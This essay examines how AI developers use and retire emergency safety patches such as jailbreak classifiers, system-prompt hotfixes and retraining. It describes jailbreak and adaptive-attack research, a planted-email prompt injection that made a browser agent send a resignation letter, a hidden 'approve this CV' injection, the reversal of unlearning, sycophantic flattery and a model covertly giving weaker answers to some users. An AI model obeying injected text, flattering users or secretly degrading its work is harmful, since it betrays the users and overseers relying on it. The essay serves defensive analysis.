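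Further testing found jailbreaks in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful on its own, so the January 2026 system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* checks the two together. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, screens all the traffic using little compute and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Xu and colleagues also tested a filter that reads internal activations. For 11 of the 13 kinds of attack, it stopped at least 96% of the successful attempts on both of their small models, but it stopped fewer than half for the other two kinds.

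Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. No attack got all eight answered at that level. Had the testers found high-risk weaknesses as often as in the older design, they would have found about four. The difference is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

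Testers had found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version either. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme built some for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the month after Anthropic published its results, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

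The effort needed to find a jailbreak may be a better measure of a patch than whether one exists. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Yet for requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 40 times as long to find one in the newer of two models released six months apart. A patch that lengthens that search from an hour to a week is useful, especially if the developer can spot the attempts in the meantime.

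False positives have also fallen. In a one-month trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new system refused 0.05% of requests, and the company estimates that it adds about 1% to computing. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares four other detectors, whose false-positive rates on a set of harmless prompts ranged from 0.1% to 2.2%. Even at these rates, harmless refusals could far outnumber attacks, because jailbreak attempts are presumably rare. If one request in 10,000 were a real attack, a rate of 0.05% would mean about five harmless refusals for each attack, and a rate of 2.2% would mean about 220. Anthropic also found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its external classifiers did, so the rate for biologists can be much higher than the average.

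Other defences have fared badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting its methods to each one. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests typically used fixed attacks or weak automated ones.

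A classifier may do much worse on unfamiliar prompts even without an attacker who adapts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, which is worse than guessing. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only about six points. Some guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. A developer who tests a patch only on published jailbreaks could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

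Jailbreaks also change over time, partly because developers train new models to resist the old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on one month of examples became less accurate over the next nine. Weekly retraining on examples labelled by people would help but is expensive. But the jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector could keep up by retraining regularly on its own labels. Developers may be able to rely on a classifier for a long time if they keep retraining it this way, but should expect it to miss more attacks as the months pass if they don't.

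## What makes a patch provisional and what would replace it

An expiry rule assumes that the developer could build something better than the emergency patch with more time. To check this, people need to distinguish a provisional patch from a finished safeguard, and they can't do that from the technology alone. A classifier trained in a weekend and one trained over six months may have the same design and the same position in front of the model. They differ in how much the developer knew about each one when it was released, and in what drawbacks the developer accepted to release it.

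### Three marks

The easiest way to recognise a provisional patch is that it has had little testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes normal testing. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to break a close copy of the new cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic estimates they spent around 1,000 hours on it. The UK's AISI, several contractors and an automated attacker also tried. An emergency leaves no time for testing on this scale. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed the jailbreaks' severity.

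A provisional patch also tends to stop only the reported technique or symptom, without fixing the cause. The model behind Fable 5, for example, may still refer people with eating disorders to a helpline that has closed. Anthropic works around this in its own apps with a system prompt that names a different helpline. When a business connects to the model directly, without that prompt, the model may still give out the old number.

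The remaining sign that a patch is provisional is that the developer knowingly accepts some harm from it, usually the blocking of innocent requests. Every safeguard has drawbacks, so this sign counts only when the developer expects to reduce the harm and shipped the patch anyway because waiting looked worse.

A patch may have only one of these marks, and it can lose them later without any change to its code, for instance when the testing it lacked is done. Being provisional is a status rather than an inherent property of any mechanism.

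OpenAI has used retraining, which sounds permanent, as an emergency patch. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that can read web pages and email and act for the user. The agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, itself a language model, that drafts an injection, runs it against a simulation of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and tries again. In one of its attacks, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and sent the new version to every Atlas user, along with stronger safeguards around it. Although the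 retraining changed the model's weights, it was a fast response to one class of attack, and OpenAI expects to keep making such responses.

A system-prompt rule can be the right permanent fix. Helplines close and change their numbers, and it would be odd to retrain a model each time.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's block on biology questions was not strictly an emergency patch, because it shipped with Fable 5 in June 2026, when nobody had reported a fault. But Anthropic knew the block was crude, called it temporary and replaced it two months later, so it still shows what a replacement can look like.

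Earlier Claude models blocked only a small set of questions related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company was no longer certain that this was enough. Its new model could predict better than specialised programs how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore launched the model with a broad block. The alternative, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

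To make the replacement, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, and specified exemptions for harmless uses in detail. They asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the mix of requests stayed the same, roughly six in seven of the old fallbacks came from questions that the company now lets Fable 5 answer, such as what a lab result means.

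A better filter replaced the old one, a change that Constantin (2026) called "a rewrite, not a removal" in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

The new classifier is clearly better for users, but its effect on security is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that it still "generally" triggers on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends, but gives no figure for how much it misses. The old classifier's excessive breadth had a security benefit, because a jailbreak that barely fools a very broad classifier mostly gets answers to harmless questions. With a narrower classifier, a similarly small failure may allow a more harmful answer, so the new version has to be more accurate near the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows.

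Retraining the model to remove its knowledge of biology would probably have been a worse fix. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, and Anthropic wants vetted researchers to have the abilities it withholds from everybody else. It can apply a filter to some customers and not others, but retraining would remove the abilities for everyone. Although the classifier leaves the cause alone, the narrow-aim mark doesn't really fit it, because the cause is a skill that Anthropic means to keep.

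The idea of a tolerated drawback fits much better, even after August. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic plans to close that gap by verifying biologists and giving them looser safeguards, so an access programme would replace what is left of the block. Meanwhile, the block remains in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports that the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The classifier is now nearly finished for people asking about their symptoms, but still provisional for toxicologists.

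### The removal test

A permanent replacement can thus be a retrained model, a better filter or a new way of deciding who gets access. One test covers all of these. The developer takes the emergency patch away and sees whether the problem comes back:

1. Switch the patch off in a test copy of the system, and leave on everything that the developer intends to keep.
2. Rerun the original attack many times, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If an attack fails 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be about 1%.
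3. Try fresh variants that nobody used in building the replacement. Peng and colleagues' results show why: their patches all did worse on altered attacks than on familiar ones.
4. Repeat the normal release tests, including harmless requests and older jailbreaks, to make sure that nothing else has broken.

For Fable 5's biology filter, this means removing the June classifier, leaving the August one in place and checking that harmful requests are still blocked. For a retrained model, it means removing the filter or prompt rule that compensated for the old model's weakness.

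Anthropic already does something close to this with system-prompt rules. In its work on suicide and self-harm, it tests models without the system prompt to get "a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies". The Fable 5 results include scores with and without the prompt Anthropic uses in its apps. Policy experts wrote descriptions of users at risk or with bad intentions, and another Claude model played those users over several turns. A grader then checked whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table lists the models in order of release and gives the percentage of conversations in which each one did.

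| Model | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, with prompt | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 ± 9 | 82 ± 8 | 92 ± 3 | 85 ± 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 ± 10 | 85 ± 7 | 89 ± 3 | 96 ± 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58 ± 14 | 96 ± 6 | 88 ± 5 | 96 ± 3 |

The self-harm scores rise from each model to the next with the prompt but fall without it. The margins of error are wide, probably because each score is based on a few dozen conversations, so the decline may be partly chance. Still, a developer who looked only at the patched product would have seen steady progress and no reason to fix the model. This is perhaps the best evidence for premise 1 in Anthropic's published results, because it suggests that a patch can hide a fault that is getting worse.

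Fable 5's prompt rules for self-harm fail the removal test. Anthropic wrote them just before launch, after reviewers noticed that the model was suggesting substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and attaching diagnoses that the user had never mentioned. The rules made both less common. They had less effect on the model's tendency to agree that self-harm is an effective way of coping, which Anthropic says it may have to address in training. The prompt also has side effects. With it, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.01% without it, and in the table Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with the prompt than without.

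Two later models still depended on their prompts to some extent. In July 2026, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and in September it found the same for Fable 5.1. These broad results don't show whether any particular rule had become unnecessary. Testing that would mean switching rules off one at a time.

### Whether training removes a behaviour or hides it

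A fix in the weights has some advantages over a filter. It reaches every customer who uses the new model, including businesses that write their own system prompts, and it adds nothing to the cost of each request. The model can also take the whole conversation into account. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers, taken together, already provided. A filter that checks one exchange at a time would have little chance of detecting this pattern.

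The main attraction of removing an ability from a model is that a jailbreak can't extract what is no longer there. But recent experiments suggest that training mostly makes an ability harder to reach rather than removing it.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares two ways of stopping a model from giving certain answers. Safety training teaches it to refuse, while unlearning tries to undo the influence of the material it learned the answers from. The researchers then trained each model a little further on new text with a similar sentence structure and checked whether the answers returned. The models with safety training had stopped giving the answers sooner, but they recovered almost all of them within a few training steps. The unlearned models also recovered some, but consistently fewer.

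Unlearning can also be reversed with enough effort. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used several unlearning methods to lower models' scores to about 40% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. It then tested whether the knowledge could be recovered by pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction or by briefly retraining it on the subject. The paper's own method resisted strong recovery attempts the longest, but no method resisted indefinitely, and the paper describes recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

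*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) has a more encouraging result. Fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour can bring out a second behaviour that nobody was aiming for. The researchers tried to prevent this by first unlearning the second behaviour, using a method called negative preference optimisation. It minimises

$$L=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

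where $D_F$ is a set of prompts $x$ with unwanted answers $y$, $\pi_{\theta}$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that it assigned before unlearning. The symbols $\sigma$ and $\beta$ play much the same roles as in the formula for learned prefixes. The loss shrinks as the unwanted answers become less likely than they were at the start. Afterwards, fine-tuning still produced the intended behaviour, but the unwanted one appeared in 0% of tests, for every pair of behaviours.

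That is a very clean removal, with two qualifications. The later fine-tuning aimed at a different behaviour, which is an easier test than trying to restore the forgotten one directly. The researchers also had to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, so they call the result a proof of principle. That requirement matters less for an emergency patch, because by then somebody has already reported the problem.

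How much the other two results matter depends on who has access to the weights. A customer who uses a model through a website can't alter its activations, and can retrain it only if the developer sells that service. If customers can reach a model only that way, hiding a behaviour well may be good enough. Once a developer has released the weights, anyone can do what these researchers did.

The removal test has a related limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely AI researchers use the word "unlearning", points out that a model's answers alone can't show whether the influence of some training material has gone. That influence may survive as a general habit, or as knowledge that returns when someone rephrases the question or trains the model on harmless material. Passing the test therefore shows only that the behaviour didn't appear during it. If customers can retrain a model, its developers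 would need to add a round of retraining to the test before relying on it.

### If nothing is permanent

Jailbreaks may have no permanent fix, in which case developers could not fulfill a duty to replace every patch with one. Anthropic has said that full robustness is probably out of reach, even though it has reason to say otherwise. When it published its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic explained that the scale allows for some that exploit "a fundamental capability" and will take a long time to patch.

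In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is the command, so that the database never runs what arrives in the name field. A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, with no such division, and predicts the next token from all of it. A job applicant can therefore hide the instruction "approve this CV" in a CV, and a model that screens applications may follow it. OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is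 "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The same reasoning seems to apply to jailbreaks, even though the attacker is the user, because the developer's rules and the user's attempts to get around them also reach the model as one sequence.

A ship's permanent repair can still fail, since the surveyor requires only that it meet the standard for the hull. Likewise, a permanent replacement for an AI patch would have to meet the standard the developer sets for new releases. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim of making jailbreaks "either narrow ... or very expensive to produce". A patch that blocks one reported prompt may fall well short of that aim, while a broader classifier or a retrained model may meet it.

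Some lasting fixes don't depend on the model's judgement. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule that while a model is reading text from some person, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger's message, however persuasive, could not make an email agent built this way send a resignation letter. The agent would also be less useful, since people want it to act on their email. But a developer who adopted the rule could remove a filter for known injection phrases without much worry. David C thinks little of such filters anyway, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

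A developer might rightly keep an outer filter permanently, even with a good replacement in place. Anthropic relies on defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. These include safety training, classifiers, access controls and later analysis of misuse. If a classifier misses 5% of attacks and the model's own training fails to stop 5% of those, 0.25% of attacks succeed. Without the classifier, 5% would succeed, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. In practice they are probably related, since someone skilled enough to fool the classifier may also be good at fooling the model. The classifier would then add less protection, but it could still be well worth keeping.

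Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, from the software company's research blog, is more critical of such filters. It compares them with the firewalls that some companies put in front of insecure websites. Those firewalls are a useful safety net but no substitute for a secure site. The main weakness is that a small filtering model may fail to decode a puzzle or role-play that the larger model behind it understands and obeys, while a filter as capable as the main model would slow down every request. Anthropic's newer probes avoid some of this problem by reading the main model's activations. The firewall comparison is a stronger objection to a filter used alone than to one that backs up a well-trained model.

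In a layered defence, a failed removal test shows that the developer can't yet remove the patch, but not that the patch is a stopgap, because switching off any useful layer will make things worse. A patch can stop being provisional if the developer either replaces it or puts it through the normal release tests and shows that its remaining drawbacks are acceptable indefinitely. The second route is easy to abuse, because calling a patch permanent takes less work than improving it. A developer who takes that route should have to publish the same evidence as for a new safeguard, including what the patch wrongly blocks.

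Premise 1 is strongest when a developer uses a crude safeguard in place of something it knows how to do better. Fable 5's first biology classifier was one such safeguard, and its self-harm rules may be another, if training can fix what the prompt could not. For jailbreaks in general, only a weaker form of the premise holds. The developer can usually build a replacement that is harder to break or blocks fewer innocent people, but it will often be another filter. The premise fails for a patch that is already about as good as current methods allow. Nobody can be sure on the day of the emergency which patches those are, so a duty to deliver "the permanent fix" by a fixed date would sometimes require something that doesn't exist, whereas the developer could still rerun the removal test by then.

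## What became of emergency patches at AI companies

There is little public evidence on whether developers leave emergency patches in place unless forced to remove them, because companies announce new safeguards far more often than they announce the removal of old ones. Most known cases came out because users complained or somebody compared two versions of a product. The fullest record covers Anthropic's Fable models, whose safeguards the company changed at least five times between June and November 2026.

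### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the classifiers were stricter than ideal. It had wanted to release the model quickly, and it promised to reduce false positives afterwards but gave no deadline. In the month before the launch, however, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so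 it suspended both models for everyone.

It isn't clear that there was much of an emergency. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, calling the government's response "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders of a system need to ask. Anthropic, which had shown Moussouris the report, had an obvious interest in this account, but nobody seems to have disputed its tests on other models.

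Anthropic's patch was the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported the company's admission that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It promised to refine the classifier but set no date.

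Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to say what the patch added beyond allowing the model to go back on sale.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. One category covers routine security work that looks just like an attack, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. Anthropic expected to block such requests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". This is close to an expiry condition because it specifies an event that would end the block. But it has no date, and Anthropic alone decides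 whether the event has happened.

### What the later Fable models changed

The first big change to the cybersecurity block came in September, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had made the classifiers more precise and had also changed its policy to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Fable 5.1 was therefore allowed to do most of what the Amazon researchers had tricked Fable 5 into doing in June.

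The announcement's opening summary describes the same change more flatteringly, as 60% fewer false positives. If a company decides that a kind of request is now acceptable, the number of interventions falls even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Some of the fall may also only have reversed the increase in July, whose size is unknown. But Anthropic did test the new safeguards much as it would for any release. It hired two outside organisations to attack them, also used an automated attacker, and found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class.

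Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports Anthropic's early figures of about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 overall, 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Blocks have clearly fallen since the summer, but the two cybersecurity figures can't strictly be combined, because the September figure is for Claude Code and the November one also covers Anthropic's chat and office products. If they could be, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen to 0.4 × 0.4, or about a sixth of their summer level. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders can't verify this.

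Fable 5.2 still doesn't do penetration testing or write exploits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that customers who need those things can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded. Anthropic now has better controls for known good actors, but it has used them to give those customers another version of the model, and the block on Fable remains for everybody else. That seems a sensible arrangement, but the July condition was worded so loosely that one could argue equally well that it had been met or that it hadn't.

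Annoyed customers probably did more than any promise to bring these changes about. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, complained that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The September release came with lower costs and new privacy terms for business customers, and Axios treats the looser safeguards as part of the same effort to keep customers.

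All this counts against premise 2, though less than it might seem to. Anthropic narrowed the block twice in just over four months without a deadline. But it never announced that it had retired the summer classifier, which may still be running or may have been absorbed into its successors. Users can see only that the system overall now interrupts them less.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

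Anthropic moved much faster on Fable 5's hidden limits on helping people develop rival AI models. These limits shipped with the model, so they weren't a response to an incident, but Anthropic hid them so that it could release them quickly, which is also why developers choose emergency patches. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and go out quickly with very few false positives.

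Anthropic withdrew the hidden version after about a day. On 10 June it announced that it would make the limits visible, and that week it began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time. API customers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that false positives might increase while it refined the new classifiers. The replacement was more honest but, at least at first, probably less precise. The restriction stayed, although Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

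The company estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Some of the complaints came from well-known AI researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic team leader, who all posted publicly within hours of the release (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A patch that harms very few people can evidently be short-lived if those people find out about it and others listen to them.

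### Prompt rules that go when a new model arrives

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its chat products since July 2024. According to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026), no other major AI company does so. Willison turned the archive into a version history where anyone can see what Anthropic added or deleted with each model. The archive omits the descriptions of the model's tools, which Willison considers arguably more important than the rest.

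Some of the rules are hotfixes, small corrections added in a hurry until a proper repair is ready. The prompt for Claude 3.7 had several, including instructions to think step by step when counting letters or words and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. When Claude 4 was released in May 2025, its prompt no longer included these instructions, and the new model could still count the r's in "strawberry". Claude 4 thus passed a crude version of the removal test, at least on that common question.

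Claude 4's system prompt had new hotfixes. One was an instruction not to start an answer by praising the question. Claude 4 came out about a month after OpenAI was criticized for a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which left Anthropic little time to address flattery in training.

The same thing happened between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.7, released in April. Anthropic deleted a rule against describing actions between asterisks and another against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison's explanation is that the new model "presumably" no longer had these habits. Anthropic also deleted a reminder that Donald Trump was president. The older model had learned about the 2020 election but not reliably about the 2024 one, and without the reminder it would deny that he was in office. Opus 4.7's reliable knowledge ran to January 2026, so the reminder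 in effect expired when that model was released.

By contrast, the safety rules grew in the same update. Anthropic greatly expanded its instructions on child safety and added new ones on eating disorders.

One of the deleted rules came back. In September, Breunig (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and found that the additions included the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He guesses that the habit of using these words was hard to train out of the model, or that somebody reported it too late. Fable and Opus are different lines of models, so a fix in one may never have reached the other. Even so, a developer that deletes a rule after one model stops needing it shouldn't assume that the next model won't need it.

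Anthropic also added a rule to Fable 5.1's prompt against telling people that self-harm works or helps them. Fable 5's prompt rules had done little to stop this, yet three months later the company's visible response was another prompt rule. Breunig is sure that Anthropic also trains against the behaviour, and thinks that this training is difficult because the model has also learned to agree with people. If so, the prompt rule covers whatever the training misses.

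Fable 5's prompt had a passage meant to stop users from relying on Claude too much. Under it, Claude was not to ask people to keep talking or thank them merely for getting in touch. The passage was removed in Fable 5.1 without explanation. Breunig suggests that it may have made conversations end abruptly or, in the worst case, led people to use the product less. If the second guess is right, a rule that protected users was removed because of commercial pressure. Measuring success by the number of old patches removed would still count this as progress.

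Developers sometimes cut prompts for reasons unrelated to any particular fault. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that the Fable generation works better with shorter prompts and that examples tend to limit it. A cut that large would remove some hotfixes that were no longer needed, and possibly some that were still needed.

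Apart from Shihipar's general remark, all the explanations for particular rules come from outsiders reading the prompts. Nearly all the rules that disappeared were about style or accuracy. Nobody tries to trick Claude into breaking a rule against writing "genuinely", and if Anthropic deletes such a rule too early, Claude's writing becomes slightly irritating. It would be unwise to expect rules that guard against attackers to be removed as often.

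### Goblins, and Grok's surname

OpenAI's rule about goblins is a better-documented hotfix, because the company explained both the patch and the fault. Willison quoted the rule on 28 April 2026 in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. It barred GPT-5.5 in Codex from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

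OpenAI staff first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, when its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't look alarming, and they found the cause only after GPT-5.4 made the habit worse. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The habit had then spread to answers given without the personality, partly because OpenAI trained the model on some of its own output.

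OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Retiring the personality lowered the number of goblins in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, already in training by then, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the personality. So the prompt rule was a stopgap until the first model that could benefit from the repair already under way. It took almost nothing away from users. OpenAI could have attached an expiry condition without much trouble, such as "until the first model trained on the filtered data", but it didn't announce one.

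xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, patched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 with less to show for it. Asked for its surname, the model had none to give, so it searched the web and came back with "MechaHitler", from a viral meme about an earlier Grok scandal. Asked what it thought about something, it searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI added prompt instructions that Grok should reason independently and shouldn't trust outside sources about its own identity. Later it had to add the words "even when asked" to one of them. The company said that it was monitoring the problem and would make further changes as needed, which is a promise of more patches rather than of a replacement.

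xAI publishes its prompts too, but by hand. Willison noticed that a line the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic outbursts earlier that month had never appeared in the published history. So even a company that publishes its prompts can leave out the one that matters.

### Patches that stayed for years

In June 2015, the programmer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, removed the label within days and said it was working on longer-term fixes. In January 2018, *Wired* ran tens of thousands of animal pictures through the app. The app could find pandas and poodles, but searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked the words. *The New York Times* ran a smaller test in May 2023, the latest widely reported one, and Google Photos still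 couldn't find a gorilla, nor could Apple's photo app.

By then, software could recognise images far better than in 2015, so Google could presumably have made a proper repair. The company told the *Times* that the benefit of such searches didn't outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to call unreasonable, since very few people need to search their photos for gorillas, while another mistake of the same kind would deeply insult whoever suffered it and cause a worldwide scandal for Google. Still, the stopgap had become policy without the company showing that it had fixed the underlying fault. With the label blocked, outsiders can't tell whether the software still confuses Black people with apes.

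ChatGPT's filter on certain names was less defensible. In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and restored it within days. Reporters then found at least five more names that had the same effect. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, when he had in fact exposed a bribery scandal. *Ars Technica* had come across the block on his name in mid-2023, but few people outside OpenAI seem to have noticed it for about a year and a half.

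This filter stopped the false statements about Hood by blocking every statement about anyone named Brian Hood. A researcher showed that troublemakers could also exploit it by placing a blocked name in faint type in an image, which could make ChatGPT stop mid-response when it read the image. OpenAI fixed the name that had become an internet joke, but the other five were still blocked in early December 2024.

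### A patch that lasted a day

At the other extreme, the prompt change that OpenAI made in April 2025 to restrain a sycophantic version of GPT-4o was the only defence for about a day, from late on Sunday the 27th until the rollback began on Monday. A deadline could not have made the company act much faster.

People were posting screenshots of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, which helped by making the problem obvious to everyone. Changing the release process was a more lasting repair than the rollback. OpenAI had not been testing specifically for sycophancy, and it promised to do so and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to hold back a launch.

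### How far the cases support the premise

No company set a date for removing any of these patches. The table leaves out Fable 5's first biology classifier, which also had no removal date and which Anthropic replaced after two months.

| Patch | Trigger | Known cost | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos' block on "gorilla", 2015 | Racist mislabelling | No search results for several primates | Still in place in 2023 |
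| ChatGPT's name filter, in use by 2023 | Probably false claims about real people | Conversations broke off | One name restored in days; at least five others still blocked in December 2024 |
| GPT-4o prompt change, April 2025 | Flattery | None reported | Rollback began the next day |
| Claude 3.7 hotfixes, 2025 | Miscounting, clichés | A longer prompt | Gone with Claude 4 |
| Grok 4 prompt rules, July 2025 | Odd answers about itself | None reported | Reworded; no replacement announced |
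| Claude's ban on "genuinely" and similar words | A verbal habit | Negligible | Gone in Opus 4.7, back in Fable 5.1 |
| Codex rule on goblins, April 2026 | A verbal habit | Negligible | Training changed for later models |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Fear of helping rival developers | Secretly weaker answers in 0.03% of traffic | Visible fallback within days |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, July 2026 | Amazon's report and the US order | More harmless coding requests blocked | Narrower block in September and again in November |

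Developers quickly loosened or replaced patches that annoyed paying customers or embarrassed the company, so it is too simple to say that a patch left alone tends to stay. The two that lasted for years had drawbacks that were easy to miss, and removing either one risked another scandal or perhaps a lawsuit for the company. An expiry date would do most good for patches like these, because nobody is pressing the developer to review them. It might have changed very little for Fable 5's cybersecurity block.

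How often companies release models also matters. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months, and each gave it a reason to review the old rules, much as dry-docking gives a shipowner a reason to deal with the dented plate. A surveyor decides what the shipowner has to repair, but Anthropic decides for itself which rules to keep, replace or quietly drop.

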